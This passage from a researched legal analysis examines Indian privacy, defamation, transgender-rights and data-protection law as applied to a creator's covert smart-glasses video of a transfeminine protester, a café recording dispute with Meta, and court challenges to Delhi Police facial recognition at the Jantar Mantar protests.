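The offence of stalking would cover a creator who kept returning to the same woman after she had told him to leave, but not a single brief exchange.

Section 79 comes closer, because it mentions intruding on a woman's privacy and doesn't require nudity. A prosecutor would have to prove that Parley intended to insult a woman's modesty, and wanting to make someone angry for views may not be enough. Whether Shubnam counts as a woman is a harder question. The code defines a woman as "a female human being of any age" and mentions transgender people separately. In 2025 the Andhra Pradesh High Court accepted that a trans woman could use the offence of cruelty to a wife under the old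 penal code, so a similar argument could be made here. But Shubnam describes themself as transfeminine, and the ruling came before Parliament removed the right to self-perceived gender identity.

### Does the transgender persons law cover the clip?

The abuse offence is the closest match for what happened to Shubnam. As worded in The Gazette of India (2026), it covers anyone who "harms or injures or endangers" a transgender person's well-being, "whether mental or physical". The clause does not require nudity, physical contact or repeated conduct. It also does not mention intent, although courts normally require some guilty state of mind for crimes punishable by prison.

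A prosecutor could point to the hostile questions, the edited post and the harassment that followed. The questions are the weakest part of the case because nobody has published them. It is also debatable whether posting a truthful recording of someone swearing is "emotional abuse". People who wrote transphobic comments or made degrading memes may have committed a clearer offence than Parley, though identifying so many people would take work.

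Orinam's *Tabular Explainer* (2026), written for an Indian LGBTQ+ collective, notes that the amendment kept the four offences in the 2019 law with the same penalties. The new offences centre on people accused of compelling someone to adopt a transgender identity or presentation, according to queerbeat's *A clause-by-clause breakdown of the amended Trans Act's criminal provisions* (2026).

*Decolonisation in Reverse*, an essay on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, criticises the 2019 law for punishing crimes against transgender people less severely than equivalent crimes against others. The gap is widest for sexual violence. Sexual abuse of a transgender person carries at most two years in prison under this law, while the rape of a woman carries at least ten under the criminal code.

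The amendment's narrower definition, which appears to leave out many transfeminine people, took effect on 25 May 2026. Parley filmed Shubnam in March, when the broad 2019 definition applied. He posted the clip in late May, no later than the 26th. If he posted it before the 25th, a prosecutor could argue that the old definition governed the post as well. If he posted it on or after the 25th, Shubnam would probably have to fit one of the new categories.

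A prosecution might fail even if the video was uploaded before the amendment. The defence would argue that there was no offence, because the amendment treats the people it excludes as never having been covered. A prosecutor could answer that a new definition should not erase liability that already existed. No court appears to have decided this, and the Supreme Court could strike down the definition in the pending challenge to the amendment.

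### Altering and mocking the image

Editing a video and making fun of someone are both legal in themselves. Mockery becomes defamation when it conveys a damaging allegation, for example if cuts make a person appear to say something they did not. A clip of Shubnam really swearing conveys little that is false, unless the edit hid so much of the provocation that it changed the meaning. In India, truth is a defence to criminal defamation only if publication also serves the public good.

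The memes comparing Shubnam to a cartoon character are cruel, but they don't allege anything that a court could find true or false. Until 2015, section 66A of the Information Technology Act might have covered them, because it punished sending "grossly offensive" messages online. The Supreme Court struck it down in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* because it was too vague and restricted too much speech. Police had used the section against people who criticised politicians, so its removal protected both protesters and people who mock them.

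Celebrities have had more success against altered images. In 2023 the Delhi High Court ordered several defendants to stop using the actor Anil Kapoor's name, voice and likeness without permission, including in AI-generated material. Such cases rely heavily on the commercial value of a famous face, which an unknown graphic designer cannot easily claim. In a 2010 case about dolls modelled on the singer Daler Mehndi, the same court said that caricature and parody may not infringe a person's rights in their image. Kaul's opinion in Puttaswamy is a better starting point for Shubnam. He wrote that people may be able to stop others from using their image commercially without consent, and he based this on dignity as well as money.

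### The Data Protection Act is mostly not in force

A video of a recognisable person is personal data under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023, and recording or sharing it digitally is "processing". Section 4 will allow processing only with the person's consent or for a list of "legitimate uses", none of which describes a covert prank. But section 4 does not yet apply. India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), the official text, gives three starting dates:

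- The definitions and the sections that set up the Data Protection Board took effect on 13 November 2025.
- The provisions on registering consent managers, services through which people can give and withdraw consent, took effect a year later. IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reported on 14 November 2026 that companies could now apply.
- The duties to obtain consent, the rights of individuals, the exemptions and the penalties take effect eighteen months after the first date. Sharma (2026), in *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*, gives the date for the main rules as 13 May 2027.

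Shubnam cannot rely on the Act's consent rules against Parley in December 2026, because they do not take effect until May 2027. She may be able to rely on them for copies still online then, because storing and sharing data also count as processing.

When the rules do begin, a creator like Parley may rely on section 3(c), which exempts data that an individual processes "for any personal or domestic purpose". The Act does not define that phrase. Filming friends at a birthday party clearly qualifies. Posting a stranger's face to attract a large audience does not sound personal or domestic in the ordinary sense, and earning money from the post makes the exemption harder to claim. (Whether Parley earned anything from his video is not publicly known.)

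Creators can draw a counter-argument from the Act's history. A 2019 bill, later withdrawn, denied the exemption to anyone who disclosed the data to the public or used it for professional or commercial activity. Parliament left those exclusions out of the 2023 Act. A creator could argue that Parliament deliberately widened the exemption, while Shubnam's lawyers could reply that the ordinary meaning of "personal" already excludes a public channel. European law supports the narrower reading. The EU's top court held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that publishing information about people on a website open to everyone was not a private or household activity. But the European exemption covers "purely" personal activity, and the Indian one lacks that word. A creator who earns from prank videos would probably lose this argument, though an unpaid one would have a better chance.

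The Act also exempts publicly available data, but only if the person made it public themself or someone else had a legal duty to publish it. The Act's example is a woman who posts her own details while blogging. Outlook India called this exemption a major loophole that leaves recordings in public unregulated, but the wording is narrower than that. Shubnam's reply video on Instagram would fall within the exemption, but Parley's upload would not, because Shubnam did not publish it. Parley could argue that Shubnam made their appearance public by attending the protest, but that would be a very broad reading of the wording.

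Even a successful complaint might do little for the person in the video. NeGD's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, a government guide to the law, lists a maximum penalty of Rs 50 crore (500 million rupees) for breaching the consent rules. The money goes to the government, and the Act provides no compensation for victims. The Act's right to erasure covers data that a person agreed to share, so someone filmed covertly may not be able to use it. They would have to ask the Board to act on the unlawful processing instead.

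The Act could also burden people whose filming deserves protection. The 2019 bill exempted journalism, but the 2023 Act does not. Unless the government exempts them, reporters who film a protest after May 2027 may face the same consent rules as pranksters, and professional journalists would struggle to call their work "personal".

### The Khan Market notice

The closest Indian dispute is over the video from the Khan Market café. Madhyamam's *Delhi man sends legal notice to Meta over covert recording* (2026) gives the fullest account. The man was sitting alone on 24 July 2026 when the creator approached him with unwanted questions and comments. He moved to another part of the café to get away. After the creator posted the reel, several commenters mocked the man.

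According to the Internet Freedom Foundation, Instagram had no option for reporting a privacy violation, so the man reported the reel as bullying or harassment. Instagram rejected the report and then his request for a second review. He also complained to Meta's grievance officer in India but received neither an acknowledgement nor a decision, the foundation said.

In its August notice, the foundation demanded the Rs 2.05 crore in damages, removal of the video, an apology from the creator, and that Meta and the creator preserve and disclose relevant evidence. It gave them seven days to respond. The foundation may have chosen that amount so that a suit would start in the Delhi High Court, which hears civil claims worth more than Rs 2 crore, rather than in a district court.

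The man's claim against the creator is about intrusion and publication, as Shubnam's would be. He also accuses Meta of negligently designing the glasses and their recording light, which is a more unusual claim. To win against Meta, he would have to show that it owed him a duty of care even though he had never bought its product, that a reasonable manufacturer would have done more to warn people nearby, and that Meta's failure to do so contributed to his harm.

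Foreseeable harm is easiest to show, because people had been misusing the glasses in this way for some time, and researchers and European regulators had raised concerns about the light. Causation is harder, because the creator chose to approach the man, film him and post the result, and courts are often reluctant to hold a manufacturer responsible for a customer's deliberate wrongdoing. The foundation's best reply is that the light is meant to reduce the risk of covert filming, so Meta cannot claim to be surprised by it. Meta can point in response to the light and the safeguards against covering it.

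India's consumer law would probably not offer an easier way to sue Meta. The Consumer Protection Act, 2019 allows product liability claims, but counts emotional distress as harm only when it accompanies physical injury, illness or damage to property. Humiliation on Instagram would therefore not qualify on its own.

Neither Meta nor the creator appears to have replied to the notice publicly. In late August the man's lawyer declined to comment to ThePrint because the matter was ongoing. No suit had been reported by early December. The seven days in the notice are not a legal deadline for suing, and the parties could be negotiating privately.

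If the man sues, his case may be simpler than Shubnam's. He was sitting alone in a café and had not joined any public controversy, so the exception in Rajagopal would be hard to use against him. Shubnam can point to a much larger audience and to strangers recognising them near their home. They still have time to bring a claim, since India allows one year from publication for a civil defamation suit and generally three years for civil claims with no specific time limit, such as invasion of privacy.

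## Can the police lawfully film and identify protesters this way?

Police in India can probably film a protest lawfully, within limits. Matching the protesters' faces against a database is much harder to justify, because no statute clearly allows it. No Indian court appears to have decided whether police may do such matching at a protest. The government has often focused on defending its use of video cameras, while its opponents object mainly to what police do with the pictures.

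A video shows that someone was at a protest, but an officer still has to recognise them or ask around to get their name. Face matching suggests a name, possibly the wrong one, within seconds and without the person knowing.

For both, the Puttaswamy judgment requires a law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means.

### Ordinary video

Solicitor General Tushar Mehta told the Delhi High Court on 24 July that the routine filming of protests complies with a standing order and with judicial orders (Jha, 2026, *Right to privacy claims at protest site ironic*). At least one judicial order supports him. The Supreme Court told police and state governments in 2009 to video demonstrations as fully as possible, in a case about damage to property during protests (*In Re: Destruction of Public and Private Properties*). The court wanted evidence of violence, so its direction fits the march of 20 July much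 better than the alleged filming of people eating or of women in rain-soaked clothes.

The aim is easy to defend too. Footage can show who threw a stone, and it can equally show which officer swung a baton.

Proportionality depends on what officers film and how long they keep the footage. A judge could uphold the use of a tower camera during a march but object to one that films people sleeping for 36 days, or to footage being kept with no deletion date. Threatening to send a student's picture to their parents would fail an earlier test, because it serves no legitimate policing aim.

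### Which law allows face matching?

Delhi Police first adopted facial recognition to trace missing children, after litigation in the Delhi High Court (*Sadhan Haldar v. NCT of Delhi*, 2018). An internal police order of 9 June 2022 deals with its use, but published accounts differ on which purposes it lists. About six weeks later, police said in reply to a right-to-information request that they generally restricted the technology to missing persons, "heinous cases" and the identification of dead bodies. Rahim relies on that reply, but The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026) mentioned only missing and dead people when it summarised his petition.

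Looking for a murder suspect at a protest is arguably within the police's own policy if that policy allows searches for suspects in heinous cases. If it allows searches only for the missing and the dead, nothing they did at Jantar Mantar complied with it. Even the wider version would not easily cover the many matches that police put in a catch-all category of other offences.

But an internal order is unlikely to count as a law. In *Kharak Singh v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (1962), police relied on departmental regulations to watch a man and visit his home at night. The Supreme Court held that the regulations had no statutory basis, so they could not restrict a fundamental right. It stopped the night visits but allowed police to keep watching him, because it did not think that the Constitution protected privacy. *Puttaswamy* has since overruled that view of privacy, but the requirement of a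 statutory basis still stands, which weakens the police's position.

The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act, 2022 covers photographs as well as fingerprints, iris scans and biological samples. People who have been convicted, arrested or held in preventive detention must give these "measurements" when police require them. The National Crime Records Bureau can keep the records for 75 years, but must normally destroy them if the person is acquitted and has no earlier conviction. Rahim argues that the Act gives police no power over people at a peaceful assembly. His summary omits a magistrate's power to order any person to give measurements for an investigation, which could matter here. Nobody has reported such an order for the protesters.

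The Act may therefore allow police to hold many of the photographs on an officer's phone, without allowing them to scan the people walking past. The government could reply that it needs no permission under the Act, because the Act is about making people hand over measurements and a camera makes nobody do anything. That may be correct, but it only means that the authority has to come from somewhere else. (The Act is itself under challenge in the Supreme Court.)

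Rahim also alleges that officers took protesters' fingerprints at random with a mobile app called Abhigyan and ran them against a national database, without arresting anyone. If people did not freely agree, this would be harder to defend than the cameras, because the Act specifies whose fingerprints police can demand. Rahim says only that the checks were "reportedly" carried out, and he gives no number.

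The Data Protection Act does not fill the gap. Section 17 exempts processing to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute offences from most of the Act's duties, including the duty to obtain consent, though police would still have to keep the data secure. The central government can also exempt a state agency from the whole Act on grounds such as public order. These exemptions, and the main duties they qualify, do not apply until May 2027. An exemption only removes duties under the Act, so it does not give police a power they otherwise lack.

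The remaining possible legal basis is the general duties of the police under the Delhi Police Act, 1978, which include gathering intelligence about crime and preventing it. The government's best argument may be that officers have always looked for wanted people in crowds, and that software only makes them faster. A court could readily accept this for a constable who recognises a pickpocket, but a system that measures every face in the crowd goes much further. If a general duty to prevent crime were enough, Puttaswamy's requirement of a law would hardly ever restrict the police.

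### What Malak Singh allowed

The leading judgment on police surveillance of known offenders, *Malak Singh v. State of Punjab and Haryana* (December 1980), helps both sides. Two men had objected to being on a police surveillance register. The Supreme Court accepted that police need to watch habitual offenders and do not have to give them a hearing first. But police must have reasonable grounds for putting someone on the register, and the surveillance must not be so intrusive that it offends a person's dignity or obstructs their basic freedoms. The court added that it would protect anyone police watched for reasons unconnected with preventing crime.

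Rahim reads the 1980 Malak Singh ruling as allowing police to watch particular suspects on recorded grounds, and says that they instead watched everyone. Mehta in effect answers that the system searches only for people with records, which the ruling permits. Both descriptions are partly right. Police were looking for listed people, but the software had to scan everyone else to find them, which an officer following a known suspect does not have to do. The judges had no reason to consider such a method in 1980.

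Rahim relies on the case for the rule that surveillance should be discreet, but elsewhere he complains that police filmed covertly and put up no signs. He can probably resolve this slight tension, because discreetly watching one suspect spares that person embarrassment, whereas secretly scanning a crowd prevents people from deciding whether to walk into the area being scanned.

### Is it proportionate?

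Suppose a court did find a law that authorises face matching. Identifying people wanted for serious crimes is plainly a legitimate aim. Identifying anyone with a police record is more doubtful, since people who have served a sentence or were never convicted have the same right to attend a protest as anyone else.

The court would then ask whether the method works. The system matched faces to people who were in prison at the time, which counts against it. To show that the system was useful, police would need to say how many wanted people they arrested because of it, or what violence they prevented.

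Rahim lists barricades, checks at the entrances, the Rapid Action Force (a riot-control unit) and ordinary video as less intrusive alternatives. These can keep order, but they are poor ways to find one fugitive among thousands, so this part of his argument is weaker than it first looks. A narrower kind of face matching is a better alternative. Police could search only for people wanted for violent crimes, immediately delete everyone else's face templates, and get outside approval for each use. They could also wait until somebody commits an offence and then search the footage for that person. This would be much easier to justify than scanning everyone who comes through the gate.

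The European Union takes roughly this approach. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. Even then, national law must permit it, police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand.

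A British case shows how a court might rule against the police without banning the technology. Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police after its cameras scanned faces in the crowd at a protest against an arms fair, among other places. The Court of Appeal ruled for him in 2020, mainly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. It accepted that scanning a face interferes with privacy even if police delete the data almost immediately. But it also thought the benefits had been proportionate to the harm, so the Indian police might not lose at every stage.

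### The missing privacy assessment

A privacy impact assessment is a written study of what data a system will collect, what could go wrong and how to reduce the harm, done before the system goes into use. According to The Pioneer, Rahim's petition says Delhi Police confirmed in a right-to-information reply that they had done no such assessment. The petition's grounds are more cautious, saying that nothing suggests police did one and challenging them to prove otherwise. The only reply Rahim dates is from July 2022, well before police announced the glasses, so it could not rule out a later assessment. Police do not appear to have published one.

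No Indian statute seems to require an assessment at present. When the rest of the Data Protection Act takes effect, it will require regular assessments from organisations that the government designates as "significant", but the exemption for crime will cover that duty too. If police made no assessment, they did not break a specific rule, but the omission would weaken their case on proportionality, because it is hard to show that nothing milder would have worked if police kept no record of the alternatives they considered. The government also had notice of the risks, because a 2022 discussion paper from its own think tank, NITI Aayog, identified biased training, opaque algorithms, weak privacy protection and the lack of any way to complain.

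The British court also found South Wales Police's assessment defective, because the force had wrongly assumed that it was not interfering with the privacy of people who did not match anyone.

### Aishe Ghosh's case in the Delhi High Court

Ghosh's petition, filed on 15 July 2026, mainly challenged the filming. She asked the court to declare continuous mass surveillance of peaceful protesters unconstitutional, and to stop the filming at Jantar Mantar until the authorities could show a real and imminent threat to public order. The legal news site LiveLaw reported that at an early hearing the judges asked whether police had any standard procedure for protests. They mentioned *Mazdoor Kisan Shakti Sangathan v. Union of India*, a 2018 judgment in which the Supreme Court reopened Jantar Mantar to protests and told police to draw up guidelines. NDTV reported that the court asked whether police were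 following surveillance norms.

On 24 July Mehta argued that influencers were making reels and journalists were interviewing people at the site. The Cockroach Janta Party had told supporters to film everything. "It is ironical that they are claiming privacy," he said, according to Jha. He asked the court not to issue notice, the step that formally requires the other side to respond.

Ghosh's counsel, Nandita Rao, called this a false equivalence between the state and people with phones, and pointed out that a journalist who misuses a video can be sued for defamation. An influencer can embarrass a student, but the police can also arrest them, open a criminal case or look them up in a police database. A protester who accepts the risk of embarrassment has not accepted the risk of these police actions.

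Mehta's argument does expose a practical weakness in Ghosh's petition, though, because the protesters' own reels are public and police can run facial recognition on them. LiveLaw (2026) reported that when a lawyer said at a Supreme Court hearing on 3 August that the government had identified the protesters only by facial recognition, Mehta replied that it had used social media too. Police could therefore still name people in the crowd if the police cameras were taken down, and only a limit on facial recognition would prevent that.

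The party called off the sit-in on 25 July, after Dharmendra Pradhan offered his resignation as education minister. Two days later, Mehta told the High Court that the petition was now infructuous, meaning there was nothing left to decide. ThePrint's *PIL over surveillance at Jantar Mantar protest infructuous, Centre tells Delhi HC* (2026) reported that the judges seemed inclined to agree. They advised Ghosh to "let things cool down further" and then file a general petition, in which she could ask for guidelines. Her counsel replied that the court still had something to decide, because she also wanted the police to destroy the data they had collected.

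Prasad (2026) reported in *Jantar Mantar Protests* that on 28 July the court again suggested a fresh petition, this time after Ghosh had examined the police's procedures and the Data Protection Act. This was an oral suggestion, not a ruling on whether the surveillance was lawful.

There is a sensible reason for this approach, since a petition about one sit-in is a poor basis for setting rules for every protest in Delhi. Ghosh's petition was also narrower than what had by then become the most important issue. But her counsel was right about the data, which still existed after the protesters went home. The approach also makes police practice hard to challenge, because a protest will usually end before a court rules. Indian judges have sometimes ruled anyway. In *Amit Sahni v. Commissioner of Police* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled on the Shaheen Bagh road blockade in Delhi months after police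 had cleared it, and said that protesters could not occupy public roads indefinitely.

### A. A. Rahim's petition in the Supreme Court

Rahim, who sits in the upper house for the Communist Party of India (Marxist), filed his petition on the same day, 28 July. It is a public interest litigation mainly about face matching, and secondarily about filming. The lawyer Subhash Chandran K.R. filed both Rahim's petition and Ghosh's, which may explain why their allegations are so similar.

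Rahim's claims about glasses concern only the AjnaLens kind. He does not mention Sandeep Lamba or any consumer camera glasses. If he wins exactly what he asks for, police would have to stop using face-matching glasses at peaceful protests. It would be less clear whether an officer could record a peaceful protest with his own Ray-Ban Meta glasses, unless the court extended Rahim's objection to personal phones to cover them.

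He names the government, the police, the National Crime Records Bureau and two companies: Aditya Infotech, which supplied the Ikshana van, and Dimension NXG, the firm behind AjnaLens. He includes the companies because a supplier might have access to protesters' biometric data, and nobody has disclosed an agreement that limits what it may do with that data. Making them parties lets the court give them orders directly, which matters because deleting a protester's facial data from the police system would achieve little if a copy stayed on a supplier's server.

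This is a fair concern, but there is little evidence for it, especially for the glasses. Rahim writes of "a real risk" that a private company can reach the data, and his example is the van, whose software he says the supplier maintains. On 13 August his counsel, Menaka Guruswamy, went further and told the Supreme Court that "these private entities host the data", The Pioneer reported. If BOOM is right that the glasses match faces on the officer's phone without a network connection, they don't need to send anything to AjnaLens, though they may still do so. Rahim also describes all five respondents as instrumentalities of the state. That is hard to argue for a private headset maker, so he may need the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling that people can enforce some fundamental rights against private parties.

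His requests go well beyond a ban:

- Police should stop using facial recognition at peaceful assemblies until Parliament or a legislature passes a law that authorises it. If the court will not order that, police should at least complete a data protection impact assessment before each use.
- Police should publish which devices and databases they use, the match threshold, what they do after a match, and their contracts with suppliers.
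- Anyone who was at the sit-in should be able to find out whether police hold their data, see any match score, and ask for correction or deletion, with an appeal to an independent authority.
- Police should not use the footage to build a list of protesters, or add people unconnected with any investigation to a criminal database.
- The suppliers should disclose and preserve what they hold for now, delete it later, and never use it to train or test their products.

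The fallback in the first request may be the most realistic part of the petition. Judges are often reluctant to order police to stop using a tool that officers say catches murderers, and they cannot make Parliament pass a law. They can write temporary safeguards, as the Supreme Court did for telephone tapping in *PUCL v. Union of India* (1996). The comparison is imperfect because a statute already allowed tapping and the court supplied only the procedure, whereas no statute has clearly granted the power at issue here. Adding safeguards to that power might make it look more lawful than it is.

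### The hearings and the committee

On 13 August the Supreme Court agreed to hear Rahim's petition together with earlier ones about the protests, which mostly concerned violence by police and protesters. The court had already issued an interim order in those earlier cases on 28 July, *Shailendra Mani Tripathi versus Union of India & Ors* (2026). It told the authorities to preserve all footage of the protests and to keep protesters' personal information out of the public domain "for the time being".

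The order protects protesters only against publication. Police could still search the footage, and it is debatable whether an officer who sends a photograph to one student's father has put it in the public domain. The order also requires police to keep, at least temporarily, the material that Ghosh and Rahim want destroyed. This is hard to avoid because the same recordings may prove who beat whom.

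The judges barred coercive measures against protesting students, except for people "with criminal antecedents". Police were using facial recognition to decide who had such antecedents. A student who was falsely matched could therefore have lost the court's protection before any judge had considered whether the matching was lawful.

The two sides finally argued about face matching itself on 18 August. The quotations here come from a live blog (LiveLaw, 2026) and may not be exact. Mehta said that facial recognition "only captures hardened criminals", and repeated the police's assurance about field checks. Guruswamy answered that police "collect all pictures". Her description of the technology is more accurate. Mehta was describing whom police go on to investigate, which matters for the size of the harm but does not answer the objection that no law permits the scan.

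Another senior advocate, N. Hariharan, said that the issue was constitutional and that the court could not send it to a committee. Chief Justice Surya Kant agreed that the constitutional question was for the judges, but said a committee could give an opinion for the court to examine. This division seems reasonable. The judges can establish whether a statute exists without a committee, but to assess proportionality they need to know which devices officers wore, what list was on the phones and who can see the results, and a committee can find that out.

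The court set up the committee in an order of the same date. According to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Forms 5-Member Committee Led By Ex-SC Judge Subhash Reddy* (2026), the committee's members are three retired judges, a former director of the Central Bureau of Investigation and a retired state police chief. The court asked them to consider, among other things, whether any surveillance of protesters was consistent with privacy and free assembly. None of them is a technologist, but they can call on technical experts. People can also submit evidence anonymously, which could help the women who said officers had filmed them at close range with smart glasses.

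The court put excessive force and violence against women protesters ahead of surveillance, and wanted an early interim report on those two issues. It listed the cases again for 10 September.

### Where the cases stand

Neither petition appears to have produced a ruling on surveillance by early December 2026, and the committee does not appear to have published any findings on it. Rahim's case is pending in the Supreme Court, but the status of Ghosh's is less clear. CarbonCopy's *SC to Examine Delhi Police's Use of Facial Recognition Tech During Protests* (2026), citing Business Standard, reported that the Supreme Court had tagged Rahim's petition with a similar one by Ghosh. She may have gone there instead of returning to the High Court, but The Pioneer's account of the same hearing does not mention her.

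The most important order since August favoured the police on this point, although the court did not discuss whether face matching was lawful. On 1 September, the Supreme Court quashed the protesters' cases under its special constitutional power to do "complete justice". It also barred new cases over the July events, except against the 2,873. Police can therefore act on facial recognition results while the challenge to the technology is pending.

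If police prosecute any of these people, a defendant could contest both the match and the legality of the scan, and would have a more concrete grievance than a member of Parliament suing on the public's behalf. A court that found the scan unlawful might still admit the match as evidence, because Indian courts have generally admitted relevant evidence that the authorities obtained unlawfully since *Pooran Mal v. Director of Inspection* (1973). *Puttaswamy* has begun to change this in some courts. In *Vinit Kumar v. CBI* (2019), the Bombay High Court ordered the destruction of recordings from unlawful phone taps, and Ghosh and Rahim want something similar for the records of protesters' faces.

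## Does covert filming keep people away from protests, and what could protect them?

Covert filming probably keeps some people away from protests, but nobody appears to have measured how many. Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation told Rebelo that if people can secretly film protesters and mock them online, "fewer will show up". He was predicting the combined effect of secret filming and ridicule, so turnout at the CJP protest, where most of the filming was open, can't show whether he was right. In a petition, Aishe Ghosh argued that alleged police threats to send photographs to parents and colleges had discouraged people from taking part.

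### Five women who came anyway

Writing for Feminism in India, Rashi Choudhary interviewed five women who had been at the CJP protest. Nearly all distinguished ordinary filming from state surveillance, but they did not all fear the same people.

Amisha, a student at Jawaharlal Nehru University, comes from a conservative family that opposed the protest. When she arrived on 20 July, she hid her face, mainly from the phones around her, because she thought her family would see her online. After police charged at the students with batons, she stopped caring about the cameras and thought only about her own safety and that of her friends.

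Another woman, who was preparing for the civil service exam, wore a mask. Her family did not know she was there and thought people should study for their exams instead of protesting. She worried that police recordings could count against her in the selection process. Bhoomi, a student at IIT Madras, feared that police could use the footage for blackmail. Tanushree, a master's student from Bareilly, accepted that everyone at a protest films everyone else, but she thought police could use a video to trace people later, even those who had only stood there. Hansika Madan, a recent graduate of IIT Delhi, described a milder effect. She said that without the cameras she would have felt less self-conscious and could have concentrated more on the protest.

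Choudhary also mentioned Mohit Bhardwaj, an assistant professor in Bareilly, who alleged that his college dismissed him for joining the protest, without notice or a proper inquiry. She did not report how the college learned he was there, so his case gives more reason to fear losing work than to fear police footage.

Choudhary concluded that surveillance had not deterred the women. That is true of the five she interviewed, but they had all attended, so her sample excluded anyone who stayed at home for fear of the cameras. Her interviews are better evidence of how cameras affect people who do attend, such as by making them hide, wear masks or lose concentration.

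The size of the crowd also doesn't show whether filming kept people away. The protest gained momentum after police removed Sonam Wangchuk, although officers had allegedly been filming it for four weeks by then. Anger evidently outweighed fear for many people, but the crowd might have been larger without the cameras.

### What studies of surveillance can show

The best evidence that facial recognition reduces protest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined government contracts for facial recognition with data on unrest across the country since the early 2010s. Officials buy more of the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison between places would have been misleading. The researchers instead used the weather, which affects whether people protest but not what the police have already bought. Weather that favoured protest led to less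 unrest in places that had previously bought more facial recognition than in places that had bought less.

This study measured people's actual behavior rather than their stated intentions. But the Chinese government restricts protest far more than India's does, and the contracts were for public security systems, not glasses worn by a stranger. The result is therefore more relevant to the vans and fixed cameras at Jantar Mantar than to Parley.

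In 2019 the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the city's mayor, reported on a survey of more than a thousand Londoners about live facial recognition. Among those aged 16 to 24, 38% said they would stay away from events where police were using it. The question covered events in general, not protests specifically, and some of these young people would probably still go to a protest if they cared enough about the cause.

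In a Chinese survey, Wang and colleagues asked bystanders specifically about camera glasses in six everyday scenes: a street, a mall, a meeting room, a hospital, a private party and a gym. Depending on the scene, 52% to 80% said they would avoid the camera, and 26% to 51% said they would ask the wearer to stop recording. None of the scenes was a protest. A shopper in a mall may only need to walk round a camera to avoid it, but a protester may have to cover their face or leave.

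None of these studies tested *covert* filming, which can deter only people who know it might be happening. Few people at the trans rights protest in March had much reason to worry that a stranger's glasses might be filming them, but many more people had reason to worry after Parley's clip drew nearly 15 million views. One humiliating video may therefore keep more people away from protests than hundreds of recordings that nobody hears about, which supports Gupta's emphasis on mockery.

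A better test would be to tell a random half of an organiser's mailing list about the glasses, then compare turnout in the two halves. Organisers would have reason to refuse, since the warning could reduce turnout at their own protest.

Even a good count of the crowd might miss the effect of covert filming, because people can change how they protest without staying away. In *Catch me if you can*, Mehrotra and Rout (2026) followed student groups in Delhi that protested in October against the chief election commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar. The students travelled separately or in pairs, hid their flags and badges, and appeared suddenly in small groups before police detained them. They were responding to detentions and restrictions on protest, not to cameras, but people who fear identification could make similar changes.

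### Why the risk is greater for people who are not out

A video of a student at the CJP protest reveals a political opinion, and perhaps that they weren't studying. A video from a trans rights protest may lead relatives, a landlord or an employer to guess someone's gender identity. The guess may be wrong, since supporters such as Nipunika Sachdeva also attend, but the person may still face the consequences. Ujjwal Singh, one of the queer protesters whom creators mocked in June, was thrown out of their home after the videos spread.

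Deleting a video cannot undo this, because a parent who has recognised their child will still know after Instagram removes the clip. Shubnam told Rebelo that they had lived fairly quietly for ten years, and that their reply to Parley was the first time they had appeared as themselves.

Open filming gives people a chance to turn away. If any pair of glasses might contain a camera, someone who cannot risk exposure has to cover their face for the whole protest or stay at home. There are no figures on how many people make that choice. Even if few do, they probably include many of the people the volunteers at the March protest were trying to protect.

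### What protesters' own footage proved

Filming can also protect protesters from the police. The slap on 20 July became public because people had filmed it, and the officer, Sandeep Lamba, lost his protest duties. Amnesty International verified 17 videos filmed in central Delhi that day for its account of the crackdown.

Footage also disproved a police denial. After the march, protesters posted videos of an officer carrying a baton with nails in it. Delhi Police called the videos unrelated to the protest, and the government's Press Information Bureau repeated the denial under the label "Fake". The fact-checking site Alt News (2026) then checked them in several steps:

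- It found another video of the same confrontation, with one protester recognisable in both.
- The person who posted that second video sent a screen recording of its metadata, the details a phone stores with a file. These gave the time of filming as 4:33 pm on 20 July.
- A longer version showed the baton in an officer's hand.
- The background matched a spot on Janpath, a road near Jantar Mantar.
- A protester who had confronted the officers confirmed the date, and the man who first posted the disputed video said he had filmed it himself.

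A screen recording of metadata is weaker evidence than the original file, because metadata can be changed. But BOOM separately obtained the longer video from a protester and extracted GPS coordinates that matched the location. Together with the visual match and the witnesses, the coordinates make the police denial very hard to believe.

Both outlets acknowledged that the footage does not show an officer hitting anyone with the baton. Newslaundry republished the Alt News article (Zubair, Majumder and Mahalanobish, 2026) under the headline *Fact check shows Delhi police used baton with nails at Jantar Mantar*, which goes further than the article's evidence.

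People who use force at protests may also try to block cameras. According to *Jantar Mantar to farmer protests*, a News Minute opinion piece co-written by a student leader, the men in civilian clothes who removed Wangchuk held up bedsheets to hide what they were doing. The piece also reports that protesters used social media to warn others about officers in smart glasses. Much less would be known about those glasses if people had not filmed and photographed the police.

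A ban on all recording would therefore have deprived protesters of some of their best evidence. It would also have deprived the police of evidence, such as a video that Human Rights Watch verified of protesters piling onto an officer who had fallen to the ground. A ban on smart glasses alone would have removed much less of this evidence, because nothing suggests that anyone shot these videos with glasses. But it would prevent protesters from using glasses to keep filming, with both hands free, while running from a baton charge.

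### Which measures would have helped?

No single measure would have done much for both Shubnam and the students, because Shubnam needed protection from a private creator and the platforms that spread his video, while the students needed limits on the police.

| Measure | Whom it could stop | Would it have helped Shubnam? | Would it have helped the students? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who look for glasses | Wearers willing to cooperate | Possibly | Hardly, against police |
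| A ban on the glasses at the site | The public, and police if the ban covers them | Probably, if someone enforced it | Only if it covered police |
| A clearer recording signal | Wearers who rely on secrecy | Possibly | A little |
| Faster removal | People who post the videos | Yes, more than any other measure | No, unless someone posted the footage |
| Rules on officers' devices | Police | No | Partly |

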